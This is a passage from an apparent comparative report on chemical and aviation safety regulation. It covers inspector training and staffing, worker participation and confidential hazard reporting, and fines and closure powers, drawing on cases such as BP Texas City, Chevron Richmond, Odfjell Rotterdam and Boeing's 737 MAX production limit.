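| 1 | Three, one of them advanced | Six | Every element; may lead the team or work alone |
| 2 | Two | Three | Every element, under a Level 1 leader |
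| 3 | None in process safety | None | Employee participation, training, contractors and hot work, plus emergency planning after a separate course; works under Level 1 or 2 |

The last column is a fair guide to which parts of the rule OSHA considers difficult. Training records and hot work permits resemble things that ordinary inspectors already check under other OSHA rules, but hazard analysis, mechanical integrity and management of change need a specialist.

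OSHA says that training alone does not make a competent team leader. It lets regional and local managers decide which inspections count towards the required six, since inspectors learn more at a refinery than at a warehouse. An engineer with twenty years in refining who has not met the requirements can join a team only at Level 3, but may advise it on anything. The requirements do not mention seniority or experience of dealing with executives, so an inspector can reach Level 1 without the standing to challenge a plant manager.

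Inspectors qualify by inspecting, so an agency that carries out few process safety inspections will also produce few people who can lead them. OSHA was in that position in March 2005, when explosions at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, OSHA had made one planned process safety inspection there, in 1998, although the refinery had a history of fatal accidents. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that OSHA had concentrated on workplaces with high injury rates and that few of its inspectors were trained to inspect such a plant. In 2007 the CSB asked OSHA to develop "a sufficient cadre of highly trained and experienced inspectors" and to inspect the most dangerous plants comprehensively.

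OSHA began its refinery programme that June and planned to finish in two years. By late August 2008, inspectors had finished inspecting 37 of 81 refineries, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Refiners apply safety lessons from BP Texas City explosion*. At that rate, about two and a half a month, the other 44 would have taken until early 2010.

The CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2019) explains why the board closed its recommendation. OSHA had added two advanced courses and reported that 411 federal and 293 state employees had received process safety training. The board accepted this, along with OSHA's shorter question lists, as an "acceptable alternative" to the comprehensive inspections it had asked for. The training figures are limited evidence of expertise because they include staff who advise firms but do not inspect them, and the federal employees had taken an average of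 two courses, while Level 1 requires three. The summary does not give the number of Level 1 inspectors.

### Plants per inspector

OSHA does not know exactly how many plants its rule covers. Its 2026 estimate is 8,970, excluding California, Delaware and New Jersey, which had similar rules before OSHA did. OSHA starts with the risk management plans that firms file with the EPA and adds percentages for plants the EPA does not cover, such as 25% for flammable liquids. The American Chemistry Council considers this method unreliable because the two agencies use different thresholds. The estimate is far below the 25,000 facilities that Coglianese and Lazer gave in 2003, and differences in counting may explain much of the gap.

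California funds its refinery inspectors separately, through a fee on the crude oil each refinery processes. The 2014–15 state budget introduced the fee and added 11 positions to the process safety unit, according to its *Department of Industrial Relations* chapter. By 2015 the unit had grown from 10 positions to 26, and refinery inspectors received 11 weeks of advanced technical training, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *California Agency Releases Status Report on PSM Oversight* (2015).

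In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive and the environmental regulators act jointly as the competent authority for Seveso sites, so one authority covers the dangers to both workers and the environment. It charges operators for the time it spends on them. In a 2007 post, David Michaels, who later ran OSHA, reported that Britain had 105 inspectors for high-hazard sites and inspected each site every five years.

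| Regulator | Staff | Sites | Sites per person | What the ratio leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA and state agencies | 704 with process safety training (2019) | 8,970 (2026 estimate) | 13 | Staff also have other workplaces to inspect, and some only advise firms |
| California's process safety unit | 26 positions (2015) | 15 refineries and over 1,600 others (2014) | 62 | The fee pays for refinery inspections, so the other sites get less attention |
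| Britain | 105 high-hazard inspectors (2007) | About 940 (2018) | 9 | The two figures are more than a decade apart |

California has the worst ratio of sites to trained staff in the table, but its unit works only on process safety, while an OSHA inspector with the same training may spend most of the year on building sites and warehouses. The ratio therefore makes OSHA look better staffed than it is. To visit each of their 8,970 plants every five years, as Britain did with its own, OSHA and the states would need to carry out about 1,800 inspections a year.

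From 2019 to 2022, authorities in the European Union inspected 65% of upper-tier sites at least once a year, down from 69% in the previous four years, and 86% of lower-tier sites at least every three years, up from 65%, according to the European Commission's *On the Implementation and Efficient Functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025). Several countries blamed the pandemic for less frequent visits.

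The remaining upper-tier sites were on appraisal-based programmes. The Commission's figures do not compare the visits an authority planned with the visits it made, so a country that judged its sites safe enough for a visit every two years would look the same as one that had too few inspectors to visit more often.

Emergency plans are better evidence of authorities' capacity, because the directive requires a test at least every three years. By 2022, authorities had missed that deadline for 21% of the plans for areas around upper-tier sites. They mostly cited the pandemic, but some also cited a lack of staff or money.

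### New firms for the FAA

The FAA's 2024 rule extended SMS requirements to roughly 1,850 charter and commuter operators, 715 air tour operators and 65 manufacturers, about 2,630 firms in all. The agency has 4,086 safety inspectors, according to AVweb's *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers* (2026). If two inspectors spent a week at each of these firms, the visits would take 26,300 working days, or about 130 inspectors for a year if each spent 200 days on visits. That is only 3% of the workforce, so the total number of inspectors probably matters less than whether the right ones are in the right offices and know how to judge an SMS.

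Many comments on the rule were about regulators' expertise and staffing. According to the FAA's 2024 preamble, one commenter said that the agency's short-staffed local offices would need significantly more people. Others said they had dealt with poorly trained inspectors, unclear guidance and inspectors who interpreted the same guidance differently. Inconsistency is a particular danger when a rule doesn't prescribe methods, because one inspector may accept an air tour company's notebook as a complete SMS while a colleague in the next district demands a manual.

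The FAA replied that it trains its inspectors and engineers to check firms' compliance during normal surveillance, had updated its guidance, and would continue to prepare its staff. It gave no staffing figures. Its decision not to review charter operators' systems on paper also spared its local offices some of the work that worried commenters.

The FAA has since added specialists in industrial and systems engineering to assess safety systems, according to its *AVS Workforce Plan FY 2026* (2026). Their expertise is closer to what an SMS inspector needs than experience of flying or repairing aircraft. But AVweb reported that in fiscal 2025 the agency hired 338 inspectors and lost 424, and also lost more engineers than it hired. It planned to hire 351 inspectors in fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, and to have 4,888 by 2035. If departures stayed at the 2025 level, it would still have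 ended fiscal 2026 with 73 fewer inspectors.

*Aviation Safety* (2020), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported that more than half of the FAA's inspectors and engineers would be eligible to retire by 2025. It also found that the FAA did not regularly check which skills its staff lacked. Without that check, an agency can meet its hiring target and still have nobody in a district who can judge an SMS. GAO's *Flight Simulators* (2026) reports that the number of simulators the FAA oversees rose by more than 500% between 1990 and 2025, while the number of staff in the responsible programme stayed steady.

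The transport department's inspector general has found staff shortages even at the offices that oversee large airlines. Behm (2026), the deputy inspector general, told a House committee in March that 33% of inspector positions were vacant at the office responsible for United Airlines. Yamat (2026) of the Associated Press reported that the FAA had also improperly replaced some of that office's on-site inspections with virtual ones. An inspector on a video call can see that a maintenance record exists but cannot walk into the next hangar or talk to a mechanic alone.

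Behm said that instability in management positions at the FAA office overseeing SkyWest, a regional airline, led to a loss of institutional knowledge and delayed the correction of violations. An official who arrived last month has little standing to challenge an airline executive who has run maintenance for ten years.

Airlines have had mandatory safety management systems since 2018. The FAA still has not carried out all the recommendations made since 2019 for improving its reviews of those systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources ‘Insufficient’ to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026). Charter operators will come under the same oversight next May.

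### Fees, outside auditors, borrowed experts and deeper inspections

Fees charged to the regulated industry can fund salaries and training that a legislature might not. California's fee helped more than double the size of its process safety unit within about a year. But money alone does not fill positions. The California State Auditor found a 32% vacancy rate across the state's workplace safety agency in 2023–24, and ISHN, a safety trade magazine, put the rate for the agency's inspectors at 35% in January 2026. Neither figure is specific to the process safety unit. Even with the fee, the unit has faced a proposed cut of $350,000, according to Safety+Health's *Watchdog group to California governor*. Charging by the hour, as Britain does, also gives operators a reason to resent a thorough inspection.

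Outside auditors would let a regulator draw on specialists it cannot hire. The EPA's 2024 amendments require outside auditors at some plants, though the agency now proposes to drop or limit that requirement. OSHA lets firms use their own staff for the audit required every three years, which it describes as a "self-evaluation". In aviation, the safety auditing firm WYVERN and others proposed letting private designees act for the FAA, but the FAA rejected that idea and the use of approved consultants.

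Firms usually choose and pay their outside auditors, so an auditor who fails a client may lose the next contract. If that makes auditors lenient, a clean audit is weaker evidence of competence. The Boeing engineers who certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf are even more exposed to this kind of pressure, because Boeing decides their pay.

Some auditors may also have built the system they are judging. The FAA expects more companies to sell operators a ready-made SMS and run parts of it, and a company that audits its own product has an incentive to pass it. A regulator could reduce both problems by assigning auditors itself, paying them from a common fund and re-inspecting a sample of the firms they passed. The re-inspections would still require expert staff, but far fewer than inspecting every firm would.

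Regulators can also borrow people. The European Commission runs joint visits where member states' inspectors learn from one another, and OSHA's inspectors can call on engineers and toxicologists at its technical centre in Salt Lake City. Engineers on loan from industry would know the technology best, but they might have to judge a former or future employer, and firms would worry about revealing trade secrets to a competitor's engineer. OSHA's Level 3 role is a sensible compromise because the industry expert advises while a qualified inspector leads the team.

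Another option is to inspect fewer firms more thoroughly. In the 1990s, each of OSHA's ten regions was supposed to propose five comprehensive inspections a year. Even if all of them were completed, covering today's 8,970 plants at that rate would take about 180 years. Such inspections make sense only for a short list of the most dangerous plants, as the CSB recommended. The regulator has to choose that list well, because plants left off it may conclude that they won't be inspected. Thorough inspections also train staff, a benefit that counts of visits don't measure. A Level 2 inspector who spends weeks inside a refinery with an experienced leader learns much more than one who works through a short list of questions, and will be better prepared to lead a team later.

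## The part workers play

Operators are at a plant every day, while an OSHA inspector may not come for years, so operators are often the first to know that the work no longer matches the documents. If the flow meter on the resin plant's feed line drifts and reads 10% low, operators who set the feed rate that the procedure specifies will finish the four-hour batch in about 3 hours and 36 minutes. The reaction will then give off about 1,667 megajoules of heat an hour, more than the 1,500 that the cooling system can remove. The night shift would notice that batches keep ending early, but an inspector who compared the procedure with the hazard analysis would find no fault in either.

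Regulators try to draw on workers' knowledge in different ways. Chemical rules let workers take part in the firm's safety studies and, at California's refineries, in some of its decisions. Aviation rules mainly protect people who report hazards.

### Consultation under OSHA and Seveso III

Under the PSM text in eCFR, the firm must have a participation plan and consult employees and their representatives on the hazard analyses and on the development of every other element. It must also give them access to the analyses and all other information that the rule requires it to develop, including trade secrets, subject to OSHA's procedures for confidential information. An operator can therefore look up a recommendation about a relief valve and see whether the firm has acted on it.

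The employee on the hazard analysis team who knows the process need not be an operator. A process engineer who has never worked a night shift could fill the role, and workers have no right to choose who does. OSHA's non-mandatory guidelines recommend more, including expertise in "how the work is actually performed". If an incident involved a contractor's work, the investigation team must include one of the contractor's employees.

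The rule does not define consultation. A firm could email a draft analysis to the workforce, ask for comments by Friday and file the email as proof. An inspector can check this evidence by asking the employee named on the team list what they raised at the meetings and then looking for it in the report.

The EU's Seveso III directive is less specific. It requires the SMS to address the involvement of employees, and of subcontracted staff whose work matters for safety, but leaves the form of involvement to the operator and national law. Operators must also consult personnel, including long-term subcontractors, when they draw up internal emergency plans. Including subcontractors is useful because they may know, for example, about a corroded pipe that no permanent employee has seen up close.

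### California's refinery rule

California adopted a stricter rule for petroleum refineries in 2017. It followed a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond that led 15,000 people to seek medical attention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After refinery explosions, California lawmakers move to preserve safety rules* (2026). Under the rule, published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, operating and maintenance employees and their representatives must be able to participate effectively "throughout all phases" of hazard analyses, change reviews, incident investigations and several other studies. Unions may choose the employees who join these teams, and a refinery without a union must work out a selection procedure with its workers.

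Workers also take part in the assessment a refinery must make before it cuts staff or changes shift lengths for more than 90 days. PSM's management-of-change element does not require such an assessment for staffing cuts, although a smaller crew can change the risk as much as a new valve can.

California also gives workers some power over operations:

- Any employee, including a contractor's, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm.
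- Any employee may recommend that the operator in charge of a unit shut it down, partly or completely, because of a process safety hazard.
- The operator in charge may carry out the shutdown.

The process safety management (PSM) standard comes closest to giving workers authority to stop a unit where it requires written procedures that assign emergency shutdown to qualified operators. California refineries must document each recommendation to shut down and each shutdown, and these records are good evidence for an inspector because stopping a unit costs money. A unit with no recorded shutdowns in five years may be very well run, or its operators may be afraid to stop it, and the inspector would have to ask them to find out which.

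Employees may report hazards anonymously, and the refinery must answer written reports in writing within 30 days. At least every five years, a team that includes an employee representative must assess the refinery's safety culture, including whether incentive programmes discourage reporting. A bonus for every month without an incident, for example, gives a whole crew a reason to keep quiet about a small leak.

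### The dispute over "effective participation"

Refiners and unions disagree about how much influence these rights give workers. United Steelworkers' *California Regulators Fine Refiners for Not Involving Workers in Process Safety Management* reports that a Chevron spokesman called some of the requirements complex and unclear. A lawyer argued that refiners only had to let workers review and comment on proposals, while the union says workers must help write the plans.

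The Western States Petroleum Association, the refiners' lobby, sued California in July 2019. It dropped its lawsuits in 2024 under a settlement in which regulators agreed to pursue changes to the rule. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Notice of Public Hearing* describes the changes as clarifying the language and streamlining compliance.

The draft in California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2025) would have let a refinery meet the duty of effective participation by giving advance notice of an activity and considering the input of those who took part. The refinery would not have had to accept any representative's recommendations, or delay a study because the union had failed to choose a representative. Representatives would have had to be on-site employees qualified for the task.

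The refiners' concern about delay was reasonable, because a union that is slow to name someone could hold up a study that the plant needs. But the proposed definition was close to the lawyer's reading, and a manager could "consider" an objection just by reading it. Under the existing rule, a refinery must implement the recommendations of several of its study teams through a formal corrective-action programme, so a place on the team gives workers more influence than a chance to comment.

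California's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board unanimously rejected the changes, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *California Board Rejects Changes to Refinery Worker Safety Rules* (2026). *Steelworkers, Bluegreen Alliance beat oil giant 'safety' plans* (Gruenberg, 2026), in the labour newspaper People's World, dates the vote to 18 September and describes the proposal as a bar on workers taking part in safety reviews. This overstates the change, since workers would have kept a place in the reviews but lost much of their influence.

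The rights remain in a regulation, which the board could amend. SB 966, a bill by state senator Lena Gonzalez, would have put them into statute, on the argument that refinery workers have "direct expertise" in process safety.

The Office of Senator Lena Gonzalez (2026) made that case in a March fact sheet. According to CalMatters' *SB 966* (2026), the governor's finance department opposed the bill because of its cost and the risk of further litigation, and the Assembly moved it to the inactive file on 31 August. The board's vote may also restart the litigation, because the refiners dropped their lawsuits in return for the state's efforts to change the rule.

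### Confidential reports in aviation

Part 5 requires a firm to run a confidential system through which employees can report hazards, incidents and concerns "without concern of reprisal", but it does not give them a place on a hazard study. Congress ordered that protection from reprisal for manufacturers in 2020, and the FAA applied it to every firm under Part 5, saying it had always intended the reporting system to be non-punitive.

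The protection encourages employees to report their own mistakes. A pilot who flew too close to the power line may be the only person who knows, and is unlikely to report it if doing so could end their career.

Many airlines already had such a system under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). The airline, the FAA and usually a union sign a memorandum of understanding that covers one group of employees, such as pilots or mechanics. Each party appoints a member to a committee, which tries to agree on whether to accept each report and how to correct the problem. If the committee accepts a report, the FAA generally does not seek a penalty for a violation the employee disclosed, and the airline does not discipline the employee for it. The committee excludes reports that involve crime, drugs, alcohol, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety.

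An ASAP satisfies Part 5 for the employee groups its memorandum covers. The firm must set up another confidential channel for everyone else. An airline with ASAPs for its pilots and mechanics, for example, still has to provide a confidential channel for its baggage handlers if their work affects aviation safety.

Several commenters worried that firms could no longer punish malicious acts revealed by a report. The FAA replied that a firm's safety policy must still define unacceptable behaviour and the conditions for discipline, which may include wilful disregard of procedures or regulations.

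The hard cases fall between a slip and a wilful act. For example, a pilot might take off with less fuel than the company requires because the weather is clear and the flight is short. Under an ASAP, the union and the FAA help decide how to treat that pilot's report. In an ordinary Part 5 system the firm decides alone, and a pilot who can't predict the decision may not report.

Manufacturers that hold both the type certificate and the production certificate for a product must also send the FAA a summary of their employees' reports every six months. Commenters feared that employees would withhold information if they expected a regulator to study their reports. Federal law protects these summaries from public disclosure. The FAA did not ask other kinds of firms for summaries because the law would not protect them.

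### Why the FAA did not require anonymity

The National Business Aviation Association suggested that some firms might prefer anonymous reporting because employees would feel more comfortable with it. The FAA allows anonymous systems but declined to require them, because a firm can't ask an unknown reporter for more information. An anonymous note that "the terrain warning is too quiet" leaves out the helicopter, the altitude and the noise in the cockpit. With a confidential report, a safety manager can ask the pilot for these details without telling anyone else the pilot's name.

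Confidential reporting works only if employees trust the person who holds the names. Some of the Boeing employees the expert panel interviewed did not, and they might have used an anonymous channel. California requires its refineries to offer one, although some follow-up questions about anonymous reports can't be answered.

Neither method does much to hide who made a report in a very small firm. The National Air Transportation Association told the FAA that confidential reporting becomes impossible as a business shrinks. If two of the air tour company's four pilots flew on Tuesday, the owner can narrow the source of a report about that day's flights to two people at most. The FAA acknowledged the difficulty but held that the benefits of reporting outweigh it, and told small firms to adopt formal policies on confidentiality and non-reprisal.

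In a small firm, the only real protection for workers who report a safety problem is a promise not to punish them, and the person who makes that promise often sets their pay and schedules. The FAA lets contractors run parts of a safety management system, so several small operators could hire one company to collect their reports and remove the names. That would help with general complaints about fatigue or maintenance, but less with an event that only one crew could have seen.

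### A share in decisions or protected information

| | OSHA PSM | California refineries | FAA Part 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part in hazard studies | Consultation, and one employee who knows the process on the team | Participation in all phases, by workers the union may choose | Left to the firm |
| Power to stop work | Procedures assign emergency shutdown to qualified operators | Any worker may refuse a dangerous task; the operator in charge may shut down a unit | Not covered; pilots' authority comes from other FAA rules |
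| Reporting hazards | No separate channel required | Anonymous, with a written reply within 30 days | Confidential and without reprisal, with no fixed time for a reply |

The chemical and aviation approaches bring out different information. An operator on a hazard analysis team can argue for a bigger relief valve. But if the night shift has been speeding up the feed to finish early, the operator would have to admit it in front of managers and colleagues, and PSM's participation element does not promise immunity. A pilot can admit the equivalent in a confidential report, but Part 5 gives the pilot no say in what the firm does next. California's rule, which applies only to refineries, does more than either federal rule to give workers a say and let them report problems safely.

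A firm can also collect reports instead of fixing the problems they describe. Before the Richmond fire, Chevron's own process safety experts recommended action against the type of corrosion that eventually destroyed the pipe. They made the recommendations in five reports, but managers did not carry them out, according to Cal/OSHA, which cites the US Chemical Safety Board's investigation. The pipe failed where the experts had predicted. California's process safety rule at the time did not require the company to follow the recommendations.

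Chevron already had the information, so a better reporting channel would not have prevented that fire. A duty to act on the information might have prevented it, and so might an operator with the authority to shut down the unit and the confidence to use it.

### Evidence that participation or reporting works

The case for both approaches is based more on reasoning and individual accidents than on measured results. When commenters asked for proof that an SMS lowers accident rates, the FAA acknowledged a lack of such studies and argued instead that firms that identify hazards can reduce them. The separate effect of confidential reporting is even harder to measure because it is one part of an SMS.

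California has too few refineries for its rule to give a clear answer as a natural experiment. The state had 15 in 2014. If each had a major accident once in 20 years on average, we would expect about seven accidents over the nine years since 2017, or three or four if the new rule halved the rate. But even if the rule made no difference, there would be about a one in ten chance of three or fewer. The same rule also introduced new corrosion reviews and other studies, so a fall in accidents would not show that worker participation had caused it. An explosion at Chevron's El Segundo refinery in 2025, with the participation rights in force, is equally weak evidence that they don't work.

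Near misses are far more common than accidents, so researchers could measure reporting more easily. The number of reports is a poor measure because it rises both when hazards increase and when employees become more willing to speak. A better measure is the share of known events that employees report. Suppose the air tour company's flight tracks show 40 flights too close to the power line in one year, and pilots reported 10 of them. If the tracks showed 20 such flights the next year and pilots reported 15, the share reported would have risen from 25% to 75%. The company would have good evidence that its pilots had become more willing to report, and some evidence that flights had become safer. It would not know whether the reports had made flights safer, because the new route could have done so without them.

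## Penalties and orders to stop operating

Sanctions are supposed to make a firm act on what it knows about its hazards, which Chevron's managers failed to do before the Richmond fire. Chemical and aviation regulators all begin by telling a firm to correct a fault, and all can fine it. They differ most in their power to stop work. A European authority can close a chemical site and the FAA can suspend an airline's certificate, but OSHA has to ask a court to order work to stop.

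### OSHA's citations and fines

An OSHA inspector cites a breach of a particular duty within one of the fourteen elements, such as an overdue revalidation of the hazard analysis, and sets a date for correcting it. OSHA has no separate violation for a deficient system. The maximum fine depends on the class of the violation. OSHA (2026) kept the 2025 maximums because a government shutdown prevented statisticians from producing the October price index that the law requires for adjusting them.

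| Class | What OSHA must find | Maximum in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Other-than-serious | A breach unlikely to cause death or serious harm | $16,550 |
| Serious | A breach that could well cause death or serious harm, and that the firm knew or should have known about | $16,550 |
| Repeat | A breach much like one OSHA has already cited at the firm | $165,514 |
| Wilful | Intentional disregard of the law, or plain indifference to employees' safety | $165,514 |
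| Failure to abate | A cited fault that the firm has not corrected by the deadline | $16,550 a day, generally for no more than 30 days |

Many fines start below the maximum. OSHA scores a serious violation by the severity of the possible injury and its probability. The fine starts at $16,550 for a severe and more probable injury, and at $11,823 for a severe but less probable one. Major accidents are severe and improbable, so a literal reading of the scale sets lower starting fines for the hazards that PSM is meant to control. Since July 2025, firms with up to 25 employees can also get a 70% reduction.

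An inspector who found no heat calculation in the catalyst's change file at the resin plant, an outdated operating procedure, and no evidence that the relief valve meets an engineering code could issue three serious citations, which would cost the plant at most $49,650. If the inspector could prove that managers had seen the calculation and removed it, and had knowingly left the other two faults uncorrected, three wilful citations could cost $496,542.

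A firm can contest a citation before the independent Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the deadline for correcting the fault starts only after a good-faith contest ends, so a firm with good lawyers can keep using a disputed relief valve for years.

If an inspector finds an imminent danger, OSHA can ask the managers to stop work and warn the employees, but only a federal district court can order the firm to stop. To get that order, OSHA must show that the danger could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm before ordinary enforcement could remove it. A leaking chlorine line would probably meet that test, but a poor hazard analysis almost never would, because nobody can say when the scenario it missed will occur.

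### The Texas City fines

BP settled with OSHA in September 2005, six months after the explosion at its Texas City refinery, and paid $21 million, then OSHA's largest penalty. According to OSHA's history of the case, BP also had to hire an independent auditor to examine its process safety management, and BP had to carry out every feasible recommendation. It had until 22 September 2009 to finish the corrections.

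OSHA began another inspection of the refinery in May 2009 and proposed a further $87.4 million in penalties that October. Of this, $56.7 million was for 270 faults that BP had not corrected under the settlement. The U.S. Department of Labor calculated this as $7,000 a day for 30 days, or $210,000, for each fault. The other $30.7 million was for 439 new wilful violations, at $70,000 each. The department's lawyers then discovered that OSHA had entered 29 of the uncorrected faults twice, which reduced the $56.7 million to $50.6 million.

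BP appealed. Claims Journal's *BP Refinery in Texas Hit with Record $87 Million Fine* (2009) reported that the refinery's manager described its process safety work as "among the most strenuous and comprehensive" in the industry's history. In August 2010 BP agreed to pay the full $50.6 million. It also set aside $500 million for safety work at the refinery, according to OSHA's *BP Settlement Agreement Fact Sheet*, and agreed to let outside experts oversee its work on relief and shutdown systems.

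Most of the wilful citations were not resolved until July 2012, and the U.S. Department of Labor's *BP agrees to pay more than $13 million and abate violations* describes the outcome. OSHA withdrew 110 of the 439, a quarter of them, after BP produced documents showing that the equipment was not covered by the rule, was out of service or met accepted engineering practice. BP accepted 57 as wilful and 31 as serious. The parties regrouped another 211 into 126 repeat or unclassified citations, and 30 remained in dispute. BP paid $13 million, less than half of the proposed sum. The withdrawals suggest that some of the original citations reflected BP's record-keeping more than the state of its equipment.

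In all, BP paid about $84.6 million. Four years after the first penalty of $21 million, it had still not corrected all the faults. Four more workers died at the refinery between 2006 and 2008, three of them in everyday accidents such as an electrocution. The fourth died when the top of a pressure vessel blew off, and OSHA issued four process safety citations for that accident. BP corrected the remaining faults after the second settlement, as OSHA confirmed in July 2012. But that settlement also included the $500 million programme, the outside experts and the quarterly progress reports, so the size of the fine may not have been the reason.

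OSHA did not need to go to court over the faults. In 2012 its deputy head, Jordan Barab, said that none of the uncorrected problems was "imminently dangerous", according to the Center for Public Integrity.

### Article 19 of Seveso III

Article 19 of the European Union's Seveso III directive requires authorities to close all or part of a site whose safety measures are seriously deficient, and allows them to do so when the safety report or other required documents are late. In either case, they can act without waiting for imminent danger. In judging the measures, they must take into account serious failures to carry out the actions that an inspection report called for. The operator can appeal to the body designated by national law.

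A missing safety report is easy to prove, but the directive does not define "serious deficiency". For Hungary's disaster management directorate, Domján (2021), in *Survey on Enforcement*, asked authorities in 19 countries how they apply the term. Fifteen respondents had no fixed criteria and decided case by case. Romania had put criteria into law, including a prevention policy that lacks the minimum information about the SMS and failure to carry out a risk analysis. Norway's authorities had an unpublished joint procedure that covers "serious system deviations".

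In Romania and Norway, then, bad management can be a ground for closure. Other authorities doubted that they could win such a case. A Belgian respondent thought it would be very difficult to prohibit use over procedural deficiencies without "a real, tangible safety problem". A German respondent said that authorities there mostly used technical deficiencies backed by outside experts, and would not rely on a lack of competence because it is hard to demonstrate in court.

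The court cases that Domján collected support these points. Hungarian inspectors at a fertiliser plant smelled hydrogen sulphide leaking from a tank and found dead birds nearby. They shut the equipment down, and a court upheld the decision. The Hungarian authority also tried to close a different plant on the grounds that its equipment had aged badly and it lacked the staff and means to operate safely, but a court annulled the closure for insufficient proof. In Bulgaria, the Supreme Administrative Court struck out most of a site's new permit conditions because the authority had not explained its criteria.

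Under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an inspector can issue an improvement notice for a breach of safety law and set a deadline for correcting it. An inspector who believes that an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury can issue a prohibition notice, which stops the activity at once. An improvement notice therefore suits a management failing, such as not reviewing changes at a plant, and the plant can keep working while it corrects the problem. An appeal suspends an improvement notice, but a prohibition notice normally stays in force during an appeal.

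### Closures without an accident

Between 2019 and 2022, nine member states prohibited the use of 67 sites, 0.6% of all Seveso sites, because of serious deficiencies, according to the European Commission's 2025 report. The Commission did not say how many of these prohibitions followed accidents. Domján's respondents counted 38 prohibitions in the five years before 2021. They said 13 followed an accident, plus "many" in Germany, where authorities mostly propose a prohibition after an incident. Outside Germany, most prohibitions probably did not follow an accident.

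In at least one case, inspectors stopped a petrochemical site because it was handling dangerous substances without an approved safety report. The site resumed work after the authority approved the report. The inspectors could establish that the approval was missing without judging how good the site's management was.

The best-documented closure over a failing safety system is that of Odfjell's tank terminal in Rotterdam, which stored chemicals and oil products. The Dutch Safety Board's *Odfjell Terminals Rotterdam* (2013) covers the years from 2000, when Odfjell bought the terminal, to 2012. The terminal had no major fire and no direct victims in that time, but its safety management system had "structural shortcomings". Its procedures for identifying risks missed hazards in practice. Managers did not know the condition of the tanks and pipes, and nobody tested the cooling and fire-extinguishing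 equipment between 2005 and 2011. Later tests showed that most of the storage tanks had no working protection.

Three authorities had known of the terminal's poor safety for years. They usually asked for an action plan, negotiated over it at length and seldom imposed sanctions. The safety board concluded that the environmental agency's wish for a good relationship with the company had made it "blind" to the continuing faults. Lloyd's kept renewing the terminal's environmental management certificate despite shortcomings in its own audits, and Shell, the largest customer, relied on the government for oversight.

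The authorities changed their approach after the summer of 2011, when the terminal released about 219 tonnes of flammable butane over two weeks. The company did not report the release, but a whistleblower did. The authorities then carried out surprise inspections and live tests of the fire equipment, and imposed penalties. On 20 July 2012 they ordered the company to close five tanks that lacked cooling and fire-fighting equipment, and it later had to close another 50, according to MarineLink. On 27 July Odfjell shut the whole terminal itself.

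The Odfjell case shows that authorities can halt an operation before anyone is hurt, but not that a deficient SMS is enough reason to do so. They had known about the deficiencies for years and acted after a large leak, and their evidence was fire equipment that visibly did not work. Five years later, DutchNews.nl's *Dangerous chemical companies still not up to scratch on safety* (2017) reported that the safety board had found worthwhile improvements at high-risk companies but was still not convinced that the sector was sustainably safe.

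### FAA certificates and Boeing's production limit

Since June 2015, FAA policy has been to try education, counselling and corrective measures first if they can solve the problem, as AOPA, the private pilots' association, explained to its members. The FAA's enforcement order gives its staff three kinds of response:

- **Compliance action.** A firm that made an honest mistake, and is willing and able to put it right, agrees on a remedy such as retraining or a new procedure.
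- **Administrative action.** The FAA sends a warning notice or a letter of correction, without a fine.
- **Legal enforcement.** For deliberate or reckless violations, or a firm that will not or cannot comply, the FAA can seek a civil penalty or suspend or revoke the firm's certificate.

Early in most legal cases, the FAA offers an informal conference where the firm can present evidence in its favour. A certificate holder can appeal against suspension or revocation to the National Transportation Safety Board.

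If pilots at the air tour company ignored the new route around the power line, the FAA would probably start by asking the owner to retrain them and check their flight tracks. If the owner refused, the company would risk a fine or the loss of its certificate. An indefinite suspension lasts until the certificate holder shows that it complies or is qualified. It fits an SMS failure well because it puts the burden of proof on the firm, but it would also stop the company's income from the first day.

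The FAA could hardly revoke Boeing's production certificate, because that would have halted deliveries to airlines around the world. After the 737 MAX 9 blowout in January 2024, the agency grounded 171 aircraft until their operators had inspected them. It let Boeing's factories stay open but capped 737 MAX output at 38 a month, and it would not approve a new assembly line at Everett until it was satisfied that Boeing had resolved its quality control problems, according to AJOT.

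The limit was part of a broader programme, which the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) sets out by date. A six-week audit found multiple alleged breaches of quality control requirements at Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems. In February the FAA gave Boeing 90 days to write a plan to address the audit and the expert panel's report on Boeing's safety culture. Boeing had to develop further the SMS it had committed to in 2019 and integrate it with its quality management system. By the time Boeing presented the plan in May, the FAA had made the SMS mandatory. Senior FAA officials would meet the company weekly and review its progress monthly.

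The limit may have had little effect on Boeing at first. Before the accident, Boeing had been trying to steady its output at 38 a month, although it planned to go faster later. In 2024 it built far fewer because of the investigations and a strike of almost eight weeks, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025).

The FAA relaxed its controls in stages. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some aircraft again, on alternate weeks. In October it raised the production limit to 42 a month after inspectors had reviewed the production lines (Yamat and Funk, 2025). In May 2026 Boeing got permission for 47 after testing its system at that rate, according to AviationPros. The agency asked for a written plan and for evidence from the factory floor, which is the hardest kind for a badly run firm to produce. But weaknesses in Boeing's SMS led the FAA to limit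 production only after the blowout.

### Whether closure is credible and fines matter

Closing a plant hurts its workers and customers as well as its owners, so a firm may assume that the regulator will never do it. Odfjell had good reason to assume this for a decade. The safety board thought it conceivable that local agencies had softened their approach with the port's economy in mind.

The low number of closures is only weak evidence that the threat of closure is empty. Few sites may deserve closure, and a firm that takes the threat seriously may act before a formal order is needed. In the Netherlands, three companies stopped parts of their operations themselves after authorities said they intended to prohibit those parts, and Domján's survey records no formal prohibition in these cases. Where a firm's operations can be separated, Article 19 also lets authorities close a single installation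 or storage tank instead of the whole site. The German respondent said that prohibitions there often covered only a critical installation or a single process.

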